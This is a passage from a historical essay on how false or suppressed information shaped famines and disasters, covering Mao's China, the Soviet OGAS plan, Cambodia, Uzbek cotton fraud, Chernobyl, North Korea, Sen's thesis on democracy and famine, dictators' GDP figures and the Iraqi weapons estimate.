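Meng and colleagues argue that Beijing couldn't adjust quotas quickly enough. Fan and colleagues reply that it had adjusted them before. When floods struck the Yangtze and Huai rivers in 1954, the government cut procurement in Hubei from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons. The province, which had sent out 370,000 tons the year before, received 450,000. After more floods in 1956, Hebei's procurement fell from 1.65 to 1.25 million tons.

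In each year from 1954 to 1958, a province whose harvest was 100 tons lower gave up between 24 and 31 tons less grain. This relationship disappeared in 1959 and 1960 and returned in 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that the system became rigid in those two years because Beijing did not know how far the harvests had fallen.

But an adjustment of about a quarter still leaves most of the loss with the villages. In the two-region example, the harvest in the rich region falls by 80 kilograms per head. If the government cuts the quota by a quarter of that, the region keeps 160 kilograms instead of 140. The poor region keeps about 182, so the rich region still suffers more. Meng and colleagues also cite evidence that relief in 1954 was not in proportion to the losses. The normal system could therefore have been flexible enough for a local flood but too rigid for a large national shortfall.

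Floods were also easier to report, because everyone could see them and an official could report one without admitting that party policy had failed. The government could make up for a flood by taking more grain elsewhere, and in 1954 it collected about 3.5 million extra tons from regions that hadn't flooded. In 1959 harvests fell across much of the country, so there were fewer places where it could get extra grain.

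The state did have reserves. Fan and colleagues estimate that the country's granaries held 16.5 million tons in 1960, enough to feed more than 80 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. Some of that grain was already meant for the cities, but the state could have released part of it and stopped exporting. So a shortage of state grain doesn't explain the lack of relief.

False reports and fixed quotas may also have had a common origin. Before the Great Leap, local leaders often understated their harvests to keep more grain. Meng and colleagues point out that a fixed quota protects the government against this, because a county cannot reduce this year's deliveries by claiming a bad harvest. But the same rule denies relief to a county whose harvest really is bad. They call fixed quotas and past exaggeration complementary explanations, and add that a government that could adjust its quotas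 after the harvest would not have taken too much. Such a government would still have needed harvest reports it could trust.

### Whether Mao would have acted

The argument of Fan and colleagues depends on their stated assumption that Beijing would have taken less grain from a province if it had known that people there were starving. Without that assumption, the lack of any response in 1959 and 1960 could equally mean that Mao knew about the deaths and accepted them.

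Meng and colleagues give several reasons to think Mao would have acted to stop the famine. Peasants were the party's main supporters, and he knew that famines had helped to bring down earlier dynasties. The famine cost him influence in 1962, and he reversed most of his policies once he accepted that it was happening. In 1957 he had personally warned party members not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain. These points make it unlikely that he wanted a famine, but they don't show what he would have done in 1959 if stopping one had meant giving up the Great Leap.

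The decision to sow less grain in 1959, when Mao believed there was a surplus, is better evidence. A ruler who knew that the villages were short of food but wanted to keep exporting grain would have planted more. This suggests that the leaders were mistaken in the winter of 1958–59, but it is weak evidence that they were still mistaken the following winter. The sown area rose again in 1960, before the transfers began to respond, so by then the government had probably stopped believing in the surplus.

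Mao received reports of hunger in the spring of 1959. On 17 April he read State Council documents saying that 25.17 million people in fifteen provinces did not have enough to eat. He had the documents flown to the fifteen provincial party leaders and told them to deal with the crisis at once. But he described the shortage as temporary and expected it to last two months. This was plausible, because food often ran short in rural China before the summer harvest, but a shortage on that scale was hard to reconcile with the largest harvest in Chinese history.

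Mao also had an explanation for the missing grain. In February he had circulated a report by Zhao Ziyang, a senior official in Guangdong, which claimed that villages were hiding it. But at the end of April he wrote to rural officials urging them to report real yields and ignore unrealistic orders from above, so he evidently knew that officials were exaggerating. That summer he purged Peng Dehuai at Lushan, after which officials had no reason to follow his advice to report honestly.

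The historian Frank Dikötter takes a much harsher view in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010). He relies partly on the minutes of a party meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, where Mao told officials they could take up to a third of the grain. According to Dikötter, Mao also told them it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. On this reading, Mao knew that people would starve and chose to let them.

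Anthony Garnaut, in *Hard Facts and Half-Truths* (2013), replied that Mao was talking about industrial projects. The government had started more of them than it could supply, and Mao wanted to drop half so it could finish the rest. In that context, the dying people are a metaphor for the dropped projects. Garnaut's reading fits the subject of the discussion better, so the remark is poor evidence that Mao planned to starve anyone.

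The instruction to take a third of the grain was real policy, but what it shows about Mao's intent depends on the harvest he had in mind. The official figure in March was still 375 million tons. Taking a third of that would have left 250 million tons for about 550 million rural people, roughly 455 kilograms each, which was far more than they had in 1957. Even with the corrected figure of 250 million tons, they would have kept about 300 kilograms each. With the true 1959 harvest of 170 million tons, they would have kept about 205. The order doesn't prove that Mao intended to starve the villages, but it shows how little margin he left for error after he had been told that millions were hungry.

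In *Tombstone*, Yang Jisheng puts more of the blame on the political system. In his account, Mao had so much power that officials told him what he wanted to hear, and he could dismiss whatever bad news still reached him. Fan and colleagues cite Yang's book for some of their evidence that Mao was misinformed. They compare the provincial officials to the yes-men in Canice Prendergast's economic model. But the boss in that model correctly allows for flattery, which they think Mao failed to do.

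What "Beijing" knew also depends on which people are meant. The investigators in Xinyang worked for a central party body, so some people in the capital probably knew about the deaths there months before Mao received his report in October 1960. Meng and colleagues date the first systematic response to the summer of 1960, when the government began sending workers back to the villages. Fan and colleagues see no systematic relief before 1961. Both could be right if the leaders had learned by the summer that harvests were poor but not that people were dying in such numbers. Some local officials began to report modest falls in output in 1960, but according to Fan and colleagues none of them volunteered news of the famine.

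Because of the delay, full relief would have come too late for most victims even if Mao had ordered it on the day he read the Xinyang report. Deaths had peaked in the spring of 1960, and Fan and colleagues estimate that about 15 million of the 17 million victims died before 1961.

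## Cambodia, the late Soviet Union and North Korea, 1970–1998

While China was recovering from its famine, Soviet scientists were trying to persuade their government to replace paper reports with computers. The central government could then have read a factory's figures directly, without waiting for several layers of officials to add them up and make them look better.

### The plan for a Soviet computer network

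Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, proposed in 1959 to link the computers of large factories and government agencies into one system for managing the economy. According to the blog post *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), he never won the support of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Viktor Glushkov, who became director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev in 1962, took up the idea and worked on it until his death in 1982. He called his version the All-State Automated System of Management, or OGAS from its Russian initials.

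Glushkov wanted a main computer centre in Moscow, some 200 centres in other large cities, and up to 20,000 smaller ones in factories and offices, all connected by telephone lines. Each factory would enter its stocks, output and orders, and planners could read them almost at once. Computers would then work out who should supply what to whom. He also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments, but the leadership dropped that part early.

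The ministries had good reasons to resist a network that their superiors could read, because it would have exposed hidden stocks and spare capacity. Factory managers normally concealed some of both, since planners responded to an easily met target by setting a harder one. Ministries did much the same when they bargained with Gosplan, the planning agency. The agencies at the top also competed over who would run the network, since the Central Statistical Administration collected the figures and Gosplan used them. The historian Benjamin Peters blames the failure of the Soviet networks on unregulated competition among self-interested institutions.

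*A Internyet comunista* (Santos Junior, 2024) describes how officials debated OGAS from 1962 to 1970 and then rejected part of it. At the decisive Politburo meeting in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued against the full network. Ministries then built separate computer systems, many of which could not exchange data. In *InterNyet* (2008), the historian Slava Gerovitch traces how officials circulated and revised the proposals. He writes, as quoted in the blog post, that the scientists hoped to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

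A working network would have removed some of the false information. Officials in the capital would have read a village's claim directly, without the additions made at each level above it. Computers could also have compared reports from different places. If a factory's records showed that it had sent 100 tons of steel and its customer's records showed only 80, a planner could have asked where the rest went.

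Even with a computer, someone in the village could have entered a false figure, and might have entered a larger one if the capital judged him by it directly. Comparing two reports doesn't help when both sources benefit from the same lie. Hayek's older objection, that much local knowledge never becomes a statistic, applied equally to computer and paper forms.

### Cambodia's three tons per hectare

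The Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian Communists led by Pol Pot, captured the capital, Phnom Penh, on 17 April 1975. Five years of civil war and American bombing had ruined the country's farms, and rice production was 84 per cent below its 1970 level, according to official records. The new rulers emptied the cities, abolished money, expelled foreign aid organisations and put the population to work in cooperatives. They later made people eat together and forbade them to grow, gather or cook food for themselves.

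The Khmer Rouge planned to pay for industry by exporting rice, and set a national target of three tons per hectare, nearly triple the previous yield. *Justice and Starvation in Cambodia* (DeFalco, 2023), a study of whether courts could treat the famine as a crime, notes that the country had never approached such a yield. In 2006, after more than a decade of peace and heavy investment, it still averaged about 2.5 tons.

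A draft Four-Year Plan of August 1976 forecast that Cambodia would produce 26.66 million tons of rice in 1977–80, export 6,955,400 tons of it and earn $1,390,640,000. Pol Pot told a party meeting that the planners had estimated the figures "fairly precisely". The Documentation Center of Cambodia's *Between Projected Increasing Rice Yields and Mass Hunger* gives the targets as 5,555,000 tons of unhusked rice in 1977 and 6,268,000 in 1978. For comparison, Cambodia produced about 1.8 million tons in 1985.

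Cambodia's leaders never formally issued the plan, because by the end of 1976 they believed that enemies had infiltrated the party. But the party's magazine had already announced the three-ton target in June, and the leadership based its quotas on it. The leaders had made up the harvest figure themselves before anyone had planted the rice, whereas in China local officials had made up much of the harvest that Beijing then tried to collect.

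Cambodia's planners also fixed each zone's quota in tons, not as a share of the crop. For example, a cooperative might owe one ton per hectare, a third of the expected harvest. If it grew only 1.2 tons, it would have to deliver one and keep 0.2, instead of the two tons the planners expected it to keep. A quota of one third would have left it 0.8 tons. China's quotas were rigid too, but its planners at least started from past harvests.

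Cadres, the party's local officials, could meet such a quota only by taking grain that people needed for food and seed. Taking the food starved people within months, and taking the seed reduced the next harvest. A cadre who admitted he could not deliver risked his life. Mok Heng, a district official responsible for sending rice to the leadership, was imprisoned at S-21, a security prison, in March 1977. His interrogators made him confess to years of economic sabotage, including causing starvation in the district.

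Reports of hunger did reach Cambodia's leaders. In 1976 they ordered 500,000 to 800,000 people into the Northwest Zone, the country's main rice region, to help meet its especially high quotas. In the middle of that year Ieng Thirith, the minister for social affairs, went there to investigate complaints about food, health and housing. She later told the journalist Elizabeth Becker that she saw people without homes and that many field workers had diarrhoea or malaria. She concluded that "agents had got into our ranks", and the leadership purged the zone. Officials confessed under torture to sabotaging the rice crop.

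The leaders read other accurate reports in the same way. Ke Pauk, the new head of the North Zone, sent them a telegram that listed complaints about starvation among the things "the enemy" was saying there. In a confession written at S-21 prison, Hu Nim, the former propaganda minister, claimed that the leader of the Northwest had said his best districts could not produce four tons per hectare without tractors and fuel, and had blamed the party's Standing Committee. Hu Nim confessed under torture, so his account is not reliable evidence of what the man said. But the regime's own prison files did contain a correct explanation of the food shortage, recorded as proof of treason.

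DeFalco estimates that the famine killed between 500,000 and 1.5 million people, or 10 to 20 per cent of the population. He admits that no single document proves the leaders knew their policies were causing it, but thinks the evidence as a whole strongly suggests that they did. He has better evidence that they knew about the hunger than that they accepted their policies were the cause. In his last published interview, in 1997, Pol Pot still claimed that there had been rice and that Vietnamese agents had withheld it. The rice exports are harder for Pol Pot's defenders to explain. In December 1976 Cambodia offered to sell North Korea 50,000 tons, and in September 1977 officials reported that a ship would take 5,000 tons to Madagascar.

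### Cotton that did not exist

A Chinese commune that exaggerated its grain harvest had to deliver more grain. But when officials in Soviet Uzbekistan exaggerated the cotton harvest, the state paid them for the cotton that didn't exist. Almost everyone who took part profited, and they kept it up for years.

The fraud required cooperation wherever the cotton changed hands. A farm that had missed its target bribed the ginning plant, which separates the fibre from the seeds, to sign for cotton the farm never delivered. The state paid according to the receipt, and part of the money went on further bribes. The plant could then write off the missing cotton as waste, make up the weight with damp or poor cotton, or pay a textile mill in another republic to sign for a full load. The receipts matched, so the computer comparison Glushkov had planned would have revealed nothing wrong.

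*Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (Cucciolla, 2017) reports that Moscow paid for 270,000 to 340,000 tons of non-existent Uzbek cotton each year. Between 1976 and 1983 the scheme cost the state almost 4 billion roubles. Moscow was partly responsible, because its planners wanted ever larger cotton harvests and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader until November 1982, had tolerated the corruption. Brezhnev's son-in-law Yuri Churbanov, a deputy interior minister, later received a twelve-year sentence for his part in the affair.

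Brezhnev's successor, Yuri Andropov, had run the KGB, the Soviet security service, and wanted to tighten control over the republics. In 1983 Moscow prosecutors and KGB officers began discreet inquiries in Uzbekistan. The party began a purge in 1984 and by January 1985 had removed 10 of the republic's 13 regional first secretaries. The cases officially involved more than 20,000 people.

The popular story that satellites exposed the fraud is best treated as unproven. Facts and Details' *Cotton in Uzbekistan*, for example, says that satellite pictures revealed it by showing the areas where cotton was supposed to be growing. This is possible, but the story seems to rest more on repetition than on any identified photograph or report, while the inquiries by prosecutors and the KGB are documented. Pictures would also have missed much of the fraud, because a farm could plant every hectare it claimed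 and still lie about the weight of the crop.

The investigators' findings may also be unreliable. Officials denounced one another in dozens of letters, often anonymous, and some used the campaign to settle political scores. In 1989 a deputy prosecutor-general accused the two best-known investigators, Telman Gdlian and Nikolai Ivanov, of extorting confessions, including by torture. The Uzbek authorities reviewed more than 40,000 documents and worked to rehabilitate almost 3,500 prisoners. They had a political interest in doing so, because Islam Karimov, who led the republic from 1989, was turning the affair into a story of Uzbek suffering under Moscow. Cucciolla (2017), in *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia*, adds that only part of the corruption concerned cotton and that many of the officials involved were not Uzbeks.

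### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed the fourth reactor of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Engineers elsewhere in the Soviet Union already knew about the faults that probably caused it, but the people operating the reactor did not understand them.

The reactor was an RBMK, a type that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. Water also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, and steam absorbs fewer. In certain conditions, boiling therefore increased the reactor's power, and the extra power boiled more water.

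The operators controlled the reaction by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. Each rod had a length of graphite attached beneath it. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. As the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed this water out and briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power at first, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

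Engineers discovered this effect at the Ignalina station in Lithuania in 1983. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety group, the chief design engineer told the other RBMK stations about the fault and promised to correct it, but made no changes. He also proposed limits on how far operators could withdraw the rods, and nobody imposed them. It was widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

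A 1975 accident in an RBMK reactor at Leningrad had also been a warning. Afterwards the authorities introduced a rule that operators must shut a reactor down if fewer than the equivalent of 15 control rods remained in the core, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The Chernobyl staff thought the rule was meant to keep the power even across the core. They did not know that the steam effect became much stronger with few rods inserted. The computer that calculated the number of rods was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

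So the operators had received the rule without the reason for it. The safety group found that the operators did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident, and blamed poor communication between the organisations that ran the stations. Secrecy made this worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the designers did circulate the discovery made at Ignalina. This information needed to pass between designers, regulators and power stations, rather than up to a ruler like the harvest reports, and no independent regulator had the power to make anyone act on it.

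On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They could not bring the reactor up to the planned 700 megawatts of heat, so they ran the test at 200, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. The safety group thinks inserting the rods was probably decisive, though it doesn't know for certain what started the surge.

At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts put almost all the blame on the operators. Valery Legasov, their leading speaker, mentioned weaknesses in the design, but the Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted him as saying that the designer was guilty only of not foreseeing "the awkward and silly acts of the operators". The safety group largely accepted this account in its first report. But when Western analysts tried to reproduce the surge from the Soviet data, some of their models produced too weak a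 surge, so they looked for a missing cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

The revised report of 1992 withdrew several accusations, including the first report's claim that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts. No such rule existed. The group still criticised the operators severely for changing the test as they went along. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised report misunderstood the flow of cooling water. He knew the reactor well, but he was also defending himself. Legasov, in a passage quoted by the British-based Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), blamed neglect by scientific managers and designers and called the accident the inevitable result of the Soviet economic system.

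The first reports of the accident were falsely reassuring. Many of the station's instruments could measure no more than 3.6 roentgens per hour, and managers reported this figure as the true radiation level. They also insisted for hours that the reactor was intact. A government commission arrived that evening and soon realised these reports were wrong. It evacuated Pripyat, the neighbouring town of almost 50,000 people, on the afternoon of 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion.

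The Soviet government did not publicly announce the Chernobyl accident until the evening of 28 April 1986. By then workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden had detected the fallout, and the Swedish government was asking Moscow for an explanation. The first Soviet announcement was only a few sentences long. Confusion at Chernobyl can explain much of the first day's silence, but by the second day the authorities knew enough to evacuate the town of Pripyat and still did not warn people farther away.

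### North Korea's famine

North Korean agriculture depended on imported oil, manufactured fertiliser and electric irrigation pumps. North Korea lost its main supplier of cheap fuel when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. China then became the most important source of food and oil, but it wanted payment in hard currency and in 1994 cut its grain exports. Fertiliser plants and pumps stopped working, and harvests fell.

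Most North Koreans outside the cooperative farms received their food from the Public Distribution System, which issued rations according to age and work. An ordinary worker was supposed to get about 700 grams of grain a day. The state reduced the rations as supplies declined, and in 1991 it began urging people to eat only two meals a day. By the mid-1990s many towns, especially in the industrial north-east, had received almost no rations for months at a time.

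Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the North Korean famine than for China's, where Mao depended on inflated harvest reports. The North Korean state handed out the food itself, so records from its warehouses and ration offices showed what was missing. Local officials may well have hidden deaths or stolen grain, but nobody needed a survey to discover that a town's rations had not arrived.

The North Korean government waited until 1995 to ask for large-scale foreign aid. It first approached Japan and South Korea for rice, then appealed to the United Nations after severe floods that summer. The floods destroyed crops and stored grain, but rationing had already been failing for several years. By blaming the weather, the government could ask for help without admitting that its economic system had failed.

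The North Korean government then restricted what donors could see. The World Food Programme, the UN agency that delivered much of the aid, had to announce its inspections in advance and could not bring its own Korean speakers. Dozens of counties remained closed to it. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, withdrew in 1998 because it could not reach the people most in need. A survey that year in the accessible counties found that about three-fifths of young children were stunted. Foreign agencies could not tell whether children in the closed counties were worse off.

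Estimates of deaths in the North Korean famine vary widely. Meng and colleagues note a common belief that 2 to 3 million people died, about a tenth of the population, but warn that there are few reliable studies. The higher figures come largely from refugees. Courtland Robinson and colleagues (1999) surveyed 440 North Koreans in China about deaths in their households and found a death rate of about 43 per 1,000 a year for 1995–97. If the normal rate was about 6 per 1,000, a rate of 43 across a population of 22 million would mean some 2.4 million excess deaths in three years.

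But most of the refugees came from the province next to the Chinese border, which was among the worst affected, and hungry families had more reason to leave. Applying the death rate in their households to the whole country therefore probably gives too high a total. The interviews also missed households in which everyone died, which lowers the estimate.

Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West (2001) modelled the entire population and estimated 600,000 to 1 million deaths between 1995 and 2000. Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek (2012) compared the censuses of 1993 and 2008 and put the famine deaths at 240,000 to 420,000. Their method covers the whole country, but the government conducted both censuses, and a state can adjust a census to hide its losses, as the Soviet Union did in 1939. The North Korean government has admitted to about 220,000 deaths. Several hundred thousand is the best-supported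 range, and 1 million remains possible.

Kim Jong-il, who ruled after his father's death in 1994, knew about the shortage while people were dying. According to a text that later reached South Korea, he complained in a December 1996 speech that the food problem was creating "anarchy" and that the army was not getting enough to eat. He made the army his priority. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland argue in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that the government cut its own spending on grain imports as foreign aid arrived. In 1999 it also bought about forty fighter aircraft from Kazakhstan.

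The North Korean government may have misjudged the danger in the early 1990s, when it could still hope the shortages would pass. An open appeal for aid in 1993 might have saved many of the people who died later. From 1995 onward, the government knew of the danger and had offers of help, and the main obstacle to relief was its refusal to put food ahead of the army and its own control over the country.

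## Do open societies avoid these failures? The evidence since 1981

The famines in the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia and North Korea happened under governments that voters could not remove and newspapers could not criticize. The Indian economist Amartya Sen thought this was why nobody stopped them. His book *Poverty and Famines* (1981) argued that people often starve because they can't afford food, even where there is enough of it. In a December 1982 article in The New York Review of Books, he turned to politics. China's famine had remained largely hidden for almost twenty years, he wrote, but a famine in India with a fraction of the deaths would have caused an uproar in parliament and almost certainly forced the government to resign.

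The best-known version of the claim is in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999), which states that no "substantial" famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press.

The claim combines two mechanisms. A free press tells the government about hunger that its own officials have missed or hidden, and voters punish a government that ignores these reports. Elections are needed because news reports alone are unlikely to move a ruler who already knows about the hunger and does not care.

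Mao accepted the first half of this argument. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003), a critique of Sen, quotes him as saying in 1962, "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below." He wanted the masses to supply ideas and opinions, but he did not propose to let them replace him.

### Famine and ordinary hunger in India

India already had a procedure for preventing famine. From the 1880s, the British Famine Codes required officials to watch for warning signs such as rising prices and unusual migration, then declare a famine, hire hungry people on public works and feed those who could not work. But little forced the colonial government to declare a famine. Sen argued that after independence in 1947, the press and the opposition forced the government to act. In 1959 China had a rationing system that could have moved grain to hungry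 villages, but it had no opposition to demand that the government use it that way.

Sen recognised that democracy had not ended hunger in India. In 1982 he wrote that at least a third of rural Indians regularly went to bed hungry. Life expectancy was about 52 in India, against 64 to 69 in China. He later used death rates to compare the two countries. In 1986 India's rate was 12 per 1,000 people and China's was 7, a gap that comes to 3.9 million extra deaths a year across India's 781 million people. At that rate, India's extra deaths would exceed the toll of China's famine within eight years if the famine killed 29.5 million people, or in a little over nine years if it killed 36 million, as Yang Jisheng estimates. The comparison is crude, because death rates also depend on people's ages and on how fully officials register deaths.

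Sen's explanation was that starvation makes news and chronic undernourishment does not. Indian governments knew about the chronic hunger, so their failure to end it was not an information failure.

### Bengal in 1943

Bengal had newspapers, opposition politicians and its own provincial ministry, but officials in Delhi and London, whom Bengalis could not vote out, made many of the most important decisions. Japan conquered Burma in 1942 and cut off its rice. That October a cyclone devastated the coastal district of Midnapur. *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency* (Ó Gráda, 2010) reports that the news took nearly a fortnight to reach a senior provincial minister. Wartime censors kept the full scale of the damage from the public until January 1943.

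Sen estimated that about 3 million people died in the famine that followed. Dyson, in *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia*, used registration data for the whole province and estimated 1.8 to 2.1 million.

The censors did not hide the rice shortage itself. In February 1943 a provincial minister announced that Bengal had produced 6.9 million tons of rice and needed 9.3 million. But officials from Calcutta to London insisted that there was enough rice and that merchants and farmers were hoarding it. When they searched, they found only 100,000 tons in large stocks, about 4 per cent of the apparent shortfall. The viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, took even this as evidence of how much rice was available. Stalin had reasoned about missing grain in much the same way, and Mao later would too.

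Independent experts attacked the official estimates of rice stocks, according to History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*, and the opposition demanded that the government declare a famine. The government never did so, and the governor privately explained that a declaration would have obliged it to provide the relief laid down in the Famine Codes. By then the province also lacked the food for the prescribed rations.

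By mid-July Linlithgow had changed his mind and was urgently asking London for imports. On 31 July the war cabinet repeated that the problem was hoarding. It offered no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley. In August the Calcutta *Statesman*, which had supported the official line for months, began publishing photographs of the starving, and they made headlines around the world. On 24 September the war cabinet still refused to divert ships to carry grain before the next Indian harvest. Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, recorded Winston Churchill's view that starvation among underfed Bengalis mattered less to the war effort than starvation among Greeks.

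Bengal therefore supports Sen's argument about elections better than his argument about the press. Censorship delayed the news, but by September the war cabinet had heard about the famine from its own minister and had kept its ships for the war.

But India's record after 1947 may have other causes. Before the Bengal famine of 1943, British India had gone about 35 years without a famine on that scale, so elections can't be the only protection. *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* describes how the disaster made ending hunger a nationalist cause. An independent Indian government might have felt bound to prevent famine even without elections.

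### Bihar in 1966–67

Democratic India came closest to a major famine in the northern state of Bihar, where drought cut the grain harvest from the normal 7.4 million tons to 3.6 million. Even after very large imports, mostly American food aid, people in Bihar had about 30 per cent less grain than usual. In May 1967 labourers in the worst areas were living on about 1,200 calories a day.

*The Political Uses of Crisis* (1986) reports that governments and aid agencies were slow and reluctant to accept how serious the situation was. Bihar met its own conditions for declaring a famine by late February 1967, the month of a general election, but did not declare one until 20 April. The delay was political, so the election may have held back relief. The central government at one point admitted to 217 starvation deaths across India, then reclassified them as suicides by "voluntary starvation".

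Relief eventually reached millions of people. Politicians described the crisis in dramatic terms to attract help, and by May a school-meals programme was feeding more than 4 million children and mothers a day.

Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that Bihar had a famine by Sen's own criteria, because food consumption collapsed suddenly and labourers suffered much more than farmers. He gives a death rate of 13.9 per 1,000 in 1967, against a normal rate of about 10, which would mean about 200,000 extra deaths in a state of 52.5 million people. A separate system that registered deaths in sample areas showed no clear increase, and the sources are too inconsistent to establish which is right. If the higher figure is right, the drought killed about 4 in every 1,000 people, whereas the famine in the Chinese prefecture of Xinyang killed about 125 in every 1,000. Sen never defined how severe a famine must be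 to count as "substantial", so it is unclear whether Bihar's would qualify.

Maharashtra, in western India, handled three years of drought much better in 1970–73. At the peak, as many as 5 million people worked for cash wages on its public works. India had elections and a fairly free press during both crises, so these can't explain why Maharashtra did so much better.

### Malawi, Niger and the problem of definitions

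Malawi had held competitive elections since 1994. In 2001 its maize harvest was poor, but officials and foreign donors expected cassava and sweet potatoes to make up the difference. Stephen Devereux explains in *The Malawi Famine of 2002* that the estimates for those crops were far too high. The government had also sold almost all of its grain reserve. Aid organisations and newspapers reported deaths, and the president declared a disaster in February 2002. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to several thousand. Inflated crop estimates contributed to a famine in a democracy, although the errors seem more likely to have come from poor methods than from fear.

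In August 2005 Niger's elected president, Mamadou Tandja, told the BBC that his people looked well fed, and accused aid agencies and the opposition of exaggerating the country's food crisis. Foreign television had already shown starving children, and aid was arriving. So many children die in Niger in ordinary years that experts disagreed about whether to call the crisis a famine. Ó Gráda thinks, in *The Ripple that Drowns?* (2007), that public action, markets and food aid together tend to limit deaths in such crises. Markets and foreign aid can do this without pressure from local voters. Olivier Rubin's *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009) compared Bihar, Malawi and Niger and concluded that democratic politics had sometimes hindered relief.

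Sudan is a harder case for Sen because it had competitive elections and a free press in 1986–89, when an exceptionally severe famine struck the south during a civil war. Myhrvold-Hanssen points out that southerners had too few seats in parliament and that the press largely ignored them. The government didn't need their votes, so elections gave it little reason to save them. Nigeria had a military government in 1973–74 but fairly free newspapers, and their reports brought help to the drought-stricken north. Some authoritarian rulers tolerate a critical press because it is useful in this way.

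Defenders of Sen's claim can exclude awkward cases by saying that the country was not really democratic or that the hunger was not really a famine. The Crooked Timber blog post *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argued that Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe was democratic enough to count, because its newspapers would still have reported a famine even though the authorities harassed journalists. Many people would call it a dictatorship. *Does Democracy Avert Famine?* (Massing, 2003) reported that in India itself, families in Rajasthan and Orissa were eating bark and grass and thousands of people might have died.

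Comparisons between Indian states avoid most of this argument, because the states belong to the same democracy. Research by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, cited by Ó Gráda, found that states with higher newspaper circulation and more electoral accountability provided more generous and effective disaster relief. States where more people read newspapers may also have better administrators, so the press may not explain the whole difference.

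### Official growth and night-time light

There are too few famines to test the claim statistically with much confidence, but almost every government publishes growth figures each year. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared them with the light that satellites recorded at night. Night-time light usually increases as an economy grows, and governments do not report it themselves. His method, in simplified form, was to estimate

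log(reported GDP) = *β* × log(light) + *γ* × autocracy × log(light) + controls.

Here *β* measures how closely reported GDP follows light in the freest countries, and *γ* measures how much this relationship strengthens with each step towards autocracy on a scale from the American organisation Freedom House. If every government reported honestly and light followed output equally well everywhere, *γ* would be zero.

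Martinez found that the same increase in night-time light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so real growth of 4 per cent would be reported as 5.4 per cent. After twenty years at these rates, the reported economy would be about 30 per cent larger than the real one.

Martinez's results are hard to explain fully by supposing that autocracies' economies produce less extra light as they grow. In an earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez checked for differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity, and none explained the gap. The gap was also larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. beSpacific's *Visualizing Economic Growth in Dictatorships*,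 which reproduces a press summary of the study, adds that the gap was greatest in investment and government spending, which are easy to manipulate. It did not appear in dictatorships that were still poor enough to receive certain kinds of aid, and so could lose money by looking richer.

Night-time light is still a rough measure. The satellites could not distinguish well between the brightest parts of cities, and farms can grow more food without using more light. The 35 per cent is also an average, so it can't be used to correct any single country's figures. Democracies publish bad figures too, often without intending to deceive. *How Much Should We Trust Developing Country GDP* notes that statistical revisions raised Ghana's GDP by 60 per cent in 2010 and later Nigeria's by 89 per cent.

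An online replication called *Martinez (2022)* re-ran part of the analysis and obtained 0.0216 for one key coefficient, compared with the published 0.022. This confirms one calculation but does not test whether manipulation caused the gap that the original study found. Night-time light also cannot show whether a ruler knew his published figures were false.

### The Iraqi weapons estimate

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme.

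Much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, known as Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned. Some CIA officers doubted him, but Secretary of State Colin Powell did not hear of their doubts before he presented the claims to the United Nations. A Senate committee reported in 2004 that analysts had built new judgements on older ones without carrying over the uncertainty. Uncertain claims became firmer as they moved up the hierarchy, much as harvest figures had grown in China. The analysts also treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment, as Stalin had done when villages reported that they had no grain.

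American analysts did not risk prison for disagreeing, and some agencies did dissent, particularly about the nuclear programme. A presidential commission found in 2005 that nobody had pressured analysts into changing their judgements, but that the atmosphere had discouraged doubt. The commission had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence. In 2008 a Senate committee concluded that President George W. Bush and his officials had made some claims that the intelligence did not support. They probably believed that Iraq had weapons and exaggerated how good the evidence was.

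The American press did little to correct the error before the war. Reporters at the newspaper group Knight Ridder published officials' doubts, but *The New York Times* admitted in 2004 that it had not been sceptical enough. Independent inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency did contradict part of the estimate. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

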